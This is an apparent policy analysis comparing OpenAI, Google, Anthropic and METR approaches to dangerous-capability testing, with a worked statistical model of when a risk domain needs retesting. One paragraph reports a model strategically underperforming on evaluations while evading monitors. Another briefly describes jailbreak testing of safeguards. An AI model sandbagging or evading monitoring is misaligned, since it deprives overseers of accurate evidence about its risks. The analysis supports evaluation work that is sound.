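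One area is OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the argument, and whether the training methods reward deception. Another area is safeguards, which assessors with partial inside access would try to bypass with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). They would see whether the safeguards stop the model from increasing people's abilities in cyber offence and biology. OpenAI also wants them to test how AI agents behave around access controls and other security barriers in realistic conditions.

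These priorities fit the decision-value argument well. OpenAI had already strengthened Astra's protections because of its hacking skill, so demonstrating that skill again would have changed little. It is still unclear whether the safeguards hold, and a test that found a weakness would give the company something to fix. At Anthropic, more evidence of capability with known kinds of biological weapons would also change little, because the company intends to keep its existing protections anyway.

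However, checking a company's safety case is limited because it starts from the risks the company chose to write about. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it also wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and find risks it has missed. Assessors can do that only if they have time left for domains where neither they nor the company expects trouble. The arrangement also gives AI companies time to fix problems before assessors publish, and lets them request redactions.

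### Estimating the margin without a new test

The calculations about Heron assumed that the developer's estimates were correct. Suppose the sales training has raised the true chance that Heron is over the manipulation threshold to 30%, while the developer still believes it is 1%. A deep test of manipulation would catch 15 crossings per 100 releases, against 10 for a deep test of biology or cyber offence. It would be the best available use of an expert, but the developer would rank it joint last. A developer needs to know the margins to decide where to test, but it learns them largely by testing.

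Defenders reply that a developer usually has some evidence about a new model before testing it, because new models usually resemble older ones that people have used heavily. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from its predecessor, which ruled out dramatic differences in abilities or style of reasoning. It therefore treated its experience with the older model as a meaningful guide to the newer one. Tests that require few resources can add to this evidence, and OpenAI and Google both use them to help decide where deeper work is needed.

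The reply is convincing for a model that is a modest step up from one that experts have already examined in the same domain. It is less convincing after a large step. In its August misalignment analysis, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Narrow tuning is also a problem, because Heron resembles its predecessor in most respects and so nobody thinks to check the one that changed.

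Cheap tests can also mislead. Opus 4.6 did very well on a set of competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, although most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributed the result to leaked test material. On problems that had not leaked and that take a person roughly three minutes, the model succeeded about half the time. Without that explanation, the first result could have been read as a sign of strong hidden reasoning, which would make a model harder to monitor. This error would have caused a false alarm, which further testing can correct. If a test instead made a model look weaker than it is, experts would be assigned elsewhere and might not find the error.

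A better reply is to treat an uncertain margin as a small one. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company took a similar approach to automated research. By February 2026, it found that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions didn't depend on that judgement alone.

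This rule protects against ignorance as well as known danger, but it uses up much of the saving. A domain becomes uncertain simply from going unexamined for several releases, and the developer then has to examine it. If the developer applies the rule consistently, experts eventually examine every listed domain, which is close to requiring a minimum level of testing for each.

### Thresholds stated only in words

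A developer can't measure how close a model is to a threshold defined only in words. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training, and another at the ability to stand in for scarce specialists. Two careful experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold.

Anthropic has tried to define these phrases more precisely. For new kinds of weapons, it now describes the sort of team it means, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and puts the number of specialists a model might replace in the hundreds. These details leave less room for argument, but nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter, because it would mean building such a weapon. The definitions also change. In February the threat was a weapon far more damaging than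 COVID-19, but by July one with comparable consequences was enough. On that point at least, the company lowered the threshold, which shrinks the margin between a model and the threshold even if the model hasn't changed.

The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the February policy, one test was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. In July it revised the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and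 looks set to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since shown how difficult it is to judge whether AI progress has reached Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR used extensive private data from Anthropic to estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The central estimate is at the threshold, but the range extends well to either side. Even a precise estimate might not have settled the question, because Anthropic compares current progress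 with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, which may differ from METR's baseline.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Few outsiders can check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one reading. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

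One remedy is to add earlier thresholds that are easier to test. Anthropic's 2025 policy included one, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Testers can check this directly, and a model that fails is almost certainly far from automating a research laboratory. But such checkpoints become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, if not fully reliable, at many kinds of task that would take a specialist hours.

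Anthropic has since suggested it might add new early thresholds, and Mowshowitz would like one between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and a doubling of the speed of progress. There is a good case for this, since large effects could begin well before AI can do everything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation. Until developers have such a threshold, treating uncertain margins as small means keeping experts on automated research at every release, so concentrating tests can save time only in domains where the threshold is clearer.

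## Combining a light baseline with triggered expert testing

Concentrating tests near capability thresholds saves expert time only where a developer can tell that a model is far from a threshold. The common compromise is to check this with light tests in every listed domain and bring in experts where a trigger requires them.

Combining the two is a distinct position because it makes each kind of test easier. The light test only has to show that a model needs a closer look, not that it is dangerous. The experts no longer depend on a guess about where to look.

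The version of Heron that became manipulative through sales training had a 30% true chance of being over the manipulation threshold, but its developer believed the chance was 1%. Among 100 such releases, 30 would be over the threshold. Concentrating tests near thresholds would catch none of them, and giving each model a brief expert session that spots a tenth of crossings would catch three. If a light test flags 60% of the models that are over and a deep test then catches half of those flagged, the combination catches nine (30 × 60% × 50%). If the light test flags only 10%, the combination catches one or two, fewer than the brief sessions.

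The light test will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of models that are under the threshold, Heron's three supposedly safe domains will produce about 13 unnecessary deep tests per 100 releases, on top of about 19 justified ones. But Heron's developer has expert time for only two deep tests before release, and has already committed both to cyber offence and biology. When another domain sets off its trigger, the developer has to postpone the release, find more experts or abandon one of the planned tests. The compromise therefore needs some expert time in reserve to respond to triggers.

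### OpenAI's automated tests and optional deep dives

OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to this design. The company calls its light tests "scalable evaluations" and its deep tests "deep dives". It separated the two because it had begun to release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers other releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, such as a much more capable agent or an older model whose weights the company is about to publish. Before release, staff run the automated tests on each covered model in all three tracked domains (biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, and AI self-improvement). They test a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available tools, so the score approximates what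 a determined attacker could get the model to do.

For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The two levels of capability threshold are "High", which requires strong safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. Staff send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, along with anything that affects how to read them. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or recommend a deep dive.

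No score requires more testing, so the indicative threshold is not strictly a trigger. When a model scores above it, the group can order a deep dive, or it can accept that the model has crossed the capability threshold and move on to safeguards, which is sensible when the answer is obvious. When a model scores below it, the group can stop there. Outside evaluation is optional too. OpenAI arranges it if the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

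The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, although the company's board can reverse that decision. The framework has no provision for exempting a covered model from the automated tests, but it leaves discretion over which models are covered and how to respond to the scores.

It can be hard to decide which models OpenAI's framework covers. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model below the High level, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The framework covers a minor update if the model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly. But OpenAI guarantees the tests most likely to reveal a jump only for models that the framework already covers, so a jump in another model could go unnoticed.

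OpenAI has sometimes tested more widely than this minimum. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a specialised model for life-science research, lists eight biology tests but also has sections on cyber offence and self-improvement.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, describes the new version as better organised than the old one but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't say how much assurance the company needs. The same complaint applies to deep dives, since the framework sets no minimum number.

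The rewrite that Constantin reported in August may change these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in a separate document on how it complies with new laws. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security for its most capable models. OpenAI still used the same three domains and two levels in its November model report.

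### Google's full assessment of new models

Google's firmest guarantee, under version 3.1 of its framework (published on April 17, 2026), is that it assesses a new frontier model in all four of the framework's domains before first releasing it outside the company. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research combined with misalignment.

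The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which test the model on specific threat scenarios with the tools and computing power that a real system would probably have. Google brings in experts as needed, so even a full assessment doesn't guarantee a deep test in every domain. For automated research, it may also look at how much AI is speeding up Google's own work, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to try much harder than Google does.

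For later versions of the same model, Google requires another full assessment only if two conditions both hold:

1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable.

Staff check the first condition by looking at the version's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. To check the second, they can optionally run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. Google treats versions as the same model if they get their basic abilities mainly from the same original training run. A company can improve a model a lot after that run, so the two conditions may apply to a long series of releases.

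Suppose Heron were a later version of a model that Google had already assessed. Sales training would barely change its size or its science benchmark score, so staff could reasonably decide that the first condition didn't hold. Nobody would then have to test for manipulation, even though it is on Google's list. OpenAI would probably miss the same change because its framework doesn't track manipulation.

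Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to allow for progress between full assessments. For example, if a critical level were 80 points on some scale and models usually gained 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70 would give just enough warning. If progress sped up to 20 points, Google would have to lower the alert to 60 or test more often, and its framework allows for both.

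When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. If the model is far from that level and its risks remain acceptable, the response may include resetting the alert. This is a reasonable way to handle false alarms, but it also lets the company move a threshold after a model has crossed it. Outsiders would need a record of each change to judge whether it was justified or just convenient for the company.

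Google's governance body can waive the full assessment for a low-risk release even if the model has reached a critical level, provided it judges the remaining risk acceptable and has a safety case to support that judgement.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

A smaller developer may have no biologists on call. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a policy template for such companies. It combines a general capability score with light tests in each domain, which together determine when thorough testing must start.

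The developer first runs ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, along with inexpensive tests related to biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. It can also add other domains. A model stays in baseline testing only if it scores below the limit on every test and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the developer must begin fuller evaluation, which could include giving non-experts safe laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.

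METR leaves the limits blank but recommends setting them well below the scores of human experts, which deliberately produces false alarms. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, an average expert scores 38.4% and OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scores 20%. A developer that set its limit at 15% would therefore send a model like GPT-4o for fuller evaluation, although it does only about half as well as the expert.

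The general score is a useful check on the domain tests. If a model has become much better at everything, a low score on one narrow biology test deserves less trust. But the general score doesn't replace the domain tests, and it would not have revealed Heron's new skill at persuasion. The rule about special training might work better in that case. If a developer treated training in persuasion as a trigger, experts would examine Heron whatever its scores.

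The template's example limits refer to the frontier of early 2024. Raising them as the leading models improve would let a developer always count as behind the frontier. This would defeat the limits' purpose, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when rival models improve.

Once a developer has moved beyond the light baseline, it evaluates the first model that crossed a limit, then any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It repeats the evaluation at least every six months. It may skip a capability that it already has strong reason to think the model lacks. An outside organisation and an internal committee then review the results and decide which dangerous abilities the developer can rule out. OpenAI and Google make that decision internally.

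| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Google, version 3.1 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed in every listed domain | Automated tests of every covered model | An assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release | Cheap tests of the most advanced models, during development and before release |
| What prompts more testing | Usually a score above an indicative threshold | An alert threshold, or a later version that meets both conditions | Any score above its limit, or special chemical or biological training |
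| What is discretionary | Whether to order a deep dive | Whether to involve experts, and whether to run light domain tests on later versions | Whether to skip a capability that the model very probably lacks |
| Who may waive or narrow the duty | The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases of coverage; leadership has the last word | An internal governance body, for low-risk releases | Nobody, for the cheap tests, though a committee may publicly amend the policy |

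### What recent reports cover in each domain

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) shows how the company's testing shifts as models get stronger. OpenAI has tests for both the High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, only for Critical in cyber offence, and only for High in self-improvement.

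OpenAI probably tests hardest around the next threshold that is still in doubt. Its September model, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached Critical in cyber offence, so the company would have learned nothing from a new test for High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, as Critical in cyber offence and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High in self-improvement.

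The biology tests varied widely. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so the model can't easily succeed by recalling the answers. In another test, from the outside group Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. Both tests are exploratory, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

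The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13. The team found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. Its most important finding was that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

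This supports concentrating tests, since experts in a domain already known to be dangerous found a fault that the company could fix. The fault would probably not have reached ordinary users in that form, because every variant with the full production safeguards consistently refused the requests. But it left one layer of protection much weaker than in earlier models.

OpenAI's reports also include tests outside its tracked domains. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. The table below compares these reports with Anthropic's August Risk Report, which the company organises by threat. Google's column shows what its framework requires before a new model's first release, so it records a commitment to test, not a result.

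| Domain | OpenAI, September to November 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Google's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests for High and Critical, exploratory tests, and outside testing by SecureBio | Two of its four threats | Assessment |
| Cyber offence | Tests for Critical, with expert-led assessments of GPT-6 Astra | Not one of its four threats | Assessment |
| Automated AI research | Tests for High | One of its four threats, with an outside review by METR | Assessment |
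| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No guaranteed capability test, because a full study would need classified information | Not one of its four threats | Assessment, as part of a wider weapons domain |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked, because OpenAI thinks it doesn't meet its criteria for severe harm | Not one of its four threats | Assessment, against a threshold that Google calls exploratory |
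| Loss of control | No single tracked domain, but alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, some by outsiders | One of its four threats, as misalignment | Assessment, combined with automated research |

The gaps in Anthropic's column exist because its list is deliberately short, and the gaps in OpenAI's column also come mostly from what the company lists. Both companies can therefore follow their own policies fully and publish very little about manipulation or nuclear weapons. A light baseline covers only what a developer has listed, so a longer list might help detect surprises more than a better trigger would.

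Self-improvement is a good example of what routine testing adds. In July, OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High in that domain, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had. Under the 2025 framework the immediate consequences are small, because High in self-improvement requires the same security standard that High in biology and cyber offence already does. The result matters more for planning, because OpenAI treats this level as the point by which it needs substantial progress on the research and security that Critical would require.

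Most baseline results are duller than this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tried to skip the many things that have to be in a system card in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect. Supporters of a baseline can accept that description, because the dull results don't need close reading as long as somebody would notice if one changed.

### What the light test must be able to detect

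Supporters of the compromise still disagree about how good the light test has to be. METR's template suggests that a clean result is strong evidence only if the test measures something the dangerous ability requires and the model fails even after a serious effort to help it. For example, a model that can't spot a basic error in a laboratory protocol probably can't guide a novice through the whole procedure. Failing a difficult question that an attacker would never need to answer is much weaker evidence.

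Tests of this kind stop working as models improve, as Astra's perfect score in cyber offence showed. Once a model has all the basic skills, it sets off every trigger whether or not it could complete the dangerous task, so the light test can't help the developer choose where to send its experts. A developer can write harder light tests, but experts must design each one and check that a low score is still evidence that the model can't complete the dangerous task.

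A model might also do badly on purpose. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected by the company's monitors. OpenAI had largely instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding shows that Astra can do this rather than that it tends to, and other tests suggested that it respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. Still, automated tests may be especially vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, since an expert who works with the model for two weeks has more chances to notice it failing at tasks it could do the day before.

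Ordinary mistakes could also keep a score below the level that triggers expert testing. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because staff had configured the test wrongly. That benchmark doesn't measure danger, but a similar mistake could happen in a biology test.

The developer must also decide where to set the trigger. In the Heron example, the light test flagged 60% of crossings and 5% of safe results. A lower trigger might flag 80% of crossings and 20% of safe results. In manipulation, the developer would then catch 12 crossings per 100 releases instead of nine, but wasted deep tests across the three quiet domains would rise from about 13 to about 54. Someone who thinks a missed crossing could kill thousands of people may accept that tradeoff, while someone with only four biologists may object that the extra tests will be done badly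 or not at all.

### How long a clean result should count

The three policies also differ on how long a developer may go without a deep test. OpenAI's framework sets no limit. It mentions periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests but doesn't specify how often. Google's guarantee applies to each new frontier model, though one model can have many versions. METR's template sets a limit of six months, or less if effective compute grows fourfold sooner, but only for developers that have moved past the light-testing stage. The European Code's exception for similar models requires a new light test result each time but doesn't limit how old the expert work behind it can be.

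Test results for cyber offence can quickly go out of date. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. In July, OpenAI still placed GPT-5.6 below Critical, but it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical within six months of the March release. A developer that tested every six months could have found capability near High in one test and at Critical in the next.

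Other domains may change more slowly. OpenAI points out that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a more capable model does not supply. A clean result in the nuclear domain could reasonably stay valid longer than one in cyber offence, where a model can carry out most of the attack itself. This supports setting a different expiry date for each domain, but gives little reason to drop expiry dates altogether.

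An expiry date also means that experts will sometimes examine a model that the light test has cleared. If they examined a domain only after a worrying light result, the developer would learn how often the light test raises false alarms but not how often it misses a danger. Supporters of concentration would regard many checks on cleared models as wasted, since most will find nothing. But without them, the developer has no direct evidence that its clean results are reliable.

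A few checks won't provide much evidence either. If experts checked 20 clean results and found no crossing, up to 14% of clean results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence, even if the experts never missed anything. A developer that releases a model every two months and makes one check per release would need more than three years to reach 20, and by then it would probably have replaced the light test. Several developers could reach 20 sooner by pooling their results, but only if they agreed to use the same test.

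## A worked model of when a domain becomes unsafe to skip

How long a developer can safely rely on a clean result depends on how fast ability grows, how unevenly it grows, and what a missed threshold crossing would cost. The example below assigns numbers to these three factors for each of Heron's five risk domains. All the scores, growth rates and prices are invented, so the results show which assumptions matter, not how dangerous any real AI model is.

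Each domain has a score, and the capability threshold is always 100 points.

| Domain | Score | Margin | 1 ÷ margin² | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 95 | 5 | 0.04 | 77% |
| Biological weapons | 90 | 10 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 60 | 40 | 0.000625 | 1.2% |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 40 | 0.000625 | 1.2% |
| Loss of control | 60 | 40 | 0.000625 | 1.2% |

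The last column is the mathematical case for concentration.

### Dividing a fixed number of tests

Suppose for now that the scores don't change and the developer's only difficulty is noise, meaning that the same test gives a somewhat different result each time. The developer has a fixed number of tests and wants to sort the domains correctly into those above and below the threshold.

Statisticians call this a thresholding bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to work out which averages are above a given level. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares the problem to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, rather than a contest to find the best ones. It shows that a nearly optimal plan gives each option tests roughly in proportion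 to 1 ÷ margin².

The margin is squared because halving the error in an average takes four times as many results, so a margin half as wide needs four times as much testing. In the table, the values of 1 ÷ margin² add up to 0.051875. Cyber offence's value is 0.04, so it gets 0.04 ÷ 0.051875, or 77%, of the tests.

A real developer wouldn't know the margins in advance. Using the procedure from Locatelli and colleagues, it would test every domain once, then keep choosing the domain with the smallest value of √(tests so far) × estimated margin. If the estimates are right, cyber offence gets 64 tests and biology gets 16 before any of the far domains gets a second. An equal split would need 320 tests in total to give cyber offence 64, compared with 83 under this procedure.

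The advantage of concentrating tests depends on the margins being very different, and equal testing is best when they are all similar. The advantage shrinks if the developer can tolerate mistakes close to the threshold. With a tolerance of 5 points, the formula adds 5 to each margin, and the shares of testing become 63%, 28% and about 3% for each far domain.

Concentrating tests also works on real test results. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studied 824 recorded attempts by an AI agent at 70 airline customer service tasks. It weighted each failure by its consequences, so a mistaken irreversible action counted five times as much as a failed lookup. Limited to 50 attempts, an adaptive method, which learned where failures were likely, found 86% of the weighted failures possible with perfect foresight. Equal testing found 25%, partly because a third of its attempts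 went to tasks that the agent never failed. With 700 attempts, equal testing reached 81% and the adaptive methods reached nearly 100%.

These were ordinary failures, and the researchers replayed a fixed set of recordings, so no task became riskier while they were testing others. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials should be treated "only as unexamined", not as verified safe.

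### Why some sampling rules force a minimum

Even if nothing changes, a rule that divides tests by estimated margin can fail to correct an early error. If Heron's first manipulation test happens to give a score of 60 when its true score is 98, the rule will assign almost all later tests to other domains.

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) deals with this in a related problem, finding the single best option with a chosen level of confidence. It works out the ideal share of tests for each option, but those shares depend on the true averages, which the tester doesn't know. If the tester uses early estimates instead, one bad estimate can make the rule abandon an option permanently. To prevent this, the paper sets a minimum number of tests for each option. After t total tests across K options, any option with fewer than √t − K/2 tests goes next.

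If Heron applied that minimum to its five domains, each domain would need about √1,000 − 2.5 = 29 tests after 1,000 tests in total. The squared-margin formula alone would give each far domain only 12. After 10,000 tests, the minimum would be about 98 and the formula would give 120, so the minimum would no longer matter. The minimum provides the most protection early on, when the estimates are worst. Garivier and Kaufmann found that the forced tests are rarely useful but sometimes necessary. For example, if the second-best and third-best options are equally good, a procedure without forced tests might never finish.

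An option that can change needs a minimum testing rate that doesn't shrink over time. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, explain that a procedure which does extremely well when nothing changes must test weak options very rarely, so it will do badly if one of them improves. They conclude that a tester should return to every option regularly, even one that is clearly behind. The right interval is roughly √(options × tests ÷ changes), ignoring a constant factor. With five domains, 1,000 tests and two changes, that means testing each domain once in every 50 tests, or 20 times in all. With eight changes, it would be 40 times.

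Other work on options that change over time reaches the same conclusion. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) spreads a fixed share of tests evenly across the options and calls this step crucial. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) also requires some tests of every option. When its procedure detects a change in any option, it discards the old results for all of them and starts again. A developer who did the same would treat a surprise in manipulation as a reason to distrust its old result for nuclear weapons.

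However, *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, provides a counterexample. It describes procedures that watch one data stream at a time, concentrate on the most informative streams, and still detect a change almost as fast as theoretically possible. But that guarantee applies in the long-run limit, and the main version assumes that the observer knows what the data look like before and after a change. A developer that tests a few releases a year and doesn't know what a newly dangerous model's results would look like is far from meeting those conditions.

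### How long a wide margin lasts

Now suppose the developer keeps releasing new versions of Heron, and the score in each domain rises by an average of 2 points a month. The monthly change has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 4 points. If each month's change is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the total change after t months is 4 × √t points.

After six months, a far domain that started at 60 has an expected score of 72, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. That is 28 points, or 2.86 standard deviations, below the threshold, so the chance that the domain is over the threshold is 0.2%. After 12 months, the expected score is 84 and the standard deviation is 13.9 points. The gap is then only 1.15 standard deviations, and the chance is 12%.

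Doubling the wait from six to 12 months raises the risk about sixtyfold. Nearly all of the year's risk comes in the second half, so a developer that skipped the domain for six months without trouble can't infer that another six months would be just as safe. If Heron's three far domains grow independently, the chance that at least one is over the threshold after 12 months is about 33%.

These figures are the chance that a domain is over the threshold on the date itself. The chance that it was over at any point during the period is somewhat higher, 0.3% for six months and 17% for 12 months, because scores can fall from one version to the next. The higher figures would matter if the developer had released one of the versions in between.

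The calculation also assumes that the developer knew the starting score exactly. If the original test could easily have been 10 points off in either direction, the two sources of spread combine to √(9.8² + 10²) = 14 points, and the six-month chance rises from 0.2% to 2.3%. A poor measurement can therefore undermine the case for skipping a domain even if growth is ordinary.

Ability might also jump. Suppose each month brings a 2% chance of an extra 30 points in a domain, perhaps because the developer has tuned the model for something related, as with Heron's sales training. Over six months:

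- There is an 88.6% chance of no jump, which leaves a 0.2% chance of being over the threshold. This adds 0.2 percentage points.
- There is a 10.8% chance of one jump. The starting margin is then effectively 10 points, and ordinary growth gives a 58% chance of closing it. This adds 6.3 points.
- There is a 0.6% chance of two or more jumps, which almost certainly take the domain over. This adds 0.6 points.

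The total is about 7%, and almost all of it comes from cases with a jump.

| Months since the last test | Steady growth only | With jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Under 0.001% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 9 | 3% | 16% |
| 12 | 12% | 28% |

Part of the increase comes from faster growth, since jumps add an average of 0.6 points a month. But if steady growth slows to 1.4 points a month to compensate, the six-month figure is still about 5%. The size of the jumps matters more. With jumps of 15 points instead of 30, the figure falls to 1.5%, because one jump is no longer enough to bring a far domain close to its threshold.

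Assuming steady growth makes a domain far from its threshold look safe over the next few months. Some models of company default have the same mathematical problem. Zhou (1997), in *A Jump-Diffusion Approach to Modeling Credit Risk and Valuing Defaultable Securities*, notes that models in which a firm's value changes smoothly give a healthy firm no chance of defaulting in the next instant. Yet lenders charge healthy firms more for default risk than those models can explain. Adding sudden jumps in value makes an early default possible.

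Jumps also weaken any rule that waits for a sign of progress before retesting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that the frequency of testing shouldn't depend on noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too big for the developer's safeguards. In the example, one jump uses up three-quarters of a far domain's margin within a month. The 2% rate is a placeholder, however, and no calculation can settle how often real models jump.

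### What a near domain can reveal about a far one

Supporters of concentration can reply that, if abilities tend to rise together, the developer's close testing of cyber offence also provides indirect evidence about the domains far from their thresholds.

Suppose growth in cyber offence and growth in a far domain have a correlation of 0.8. After a year, the developer finds that cyber offence has risen by the expected 24 points. The expected score in the far domain stays at 84, but its standard deviation falls from 13.9 points to 8.3 (13.9 × √(1 − 0.8²)). The 16-point gap to the threshold is now 1.92 standard deviations, and without jumps the chance that the far domain is over it falls from 12% to about 3%.

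Results in the near domain can also serve as a warning. If cyber offence had risen by 38 points instead of 24, the chance for the far domain would be 28%. If it had risen by only 10, the chance would be below 0.1%. So the developer could use faster-than-expected growth in cyber offence as a trigger for testing the other domains. The trigger itself would require no extra tests, since the developer runs the cyber tests anyway.

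This works well only if the correlation is strong. With a correlation of 0.5, the on-trend result in cyber offence lowers the 12-month figure only from 12% to 9%.

The reply also depends on whether jumps hit every domain together. If they do, perhaps because of a better training method, the developer would see them in cyber offence, and normal growth there would be very reassuring. Besson and colleagues describe an equivalent result for bandits: the tester can drop forced tests if all the options change together. But if a jump affects one domain alone, as with Heron's sales training, the cyber tests can't reveal it. With separate jumps and the same 0.8 correlation in ordinary growth, the on-trend result lowers the 12-month figure only from 28% to 23%, and the six-month figure stays at about 7%.

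### When the test is worth its cost

A high probability of a crossing isn't enough to justify a test, because the developer also has to consider what testing costs. Suppose a light test costs $20,000, catches 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm for 5% of models below the threshold. Each alarm leads to a $500,000 deep test, which is always right. Suppose also that the developer can prevent all the harm from a crossing if it finds out in time.

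If p is the chance that the domain has crossed, the expected cost of starting with a light test is:

$20,000 + $500,000 × (80% × p + 5% × (1 − p))

The light test's chance of catching a crossing is 80% × p. Dividing the test's cost by that chance gives the break-even point. The test is worth running if the loss from an undetected crossing would be greater than that.

For a far domain six months after its last test, with steady growth only, the unrounded chance of a crossing is 0.21%. The chance of an alarm is therefore about 5.2%, and the expected cost of deep tests is about $25,800. Including the light test, the total is $45,800. The chance that a crossing has occurred and testing catches it is 0.168%, so the break-even loss is about $27 million.

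With jumps, the chance of a crossing is 7%. The expected cost rises to $71,250 because there are more real crossings to investigate, but the chance of catching one rises to 5.6%. The break-even loss falls to about $1.3 million.

| The developer should prefer... | If the chance is 0.2% and a miss would cost over | If the chance is 7% and a miss would cost over |
|---|---|---|
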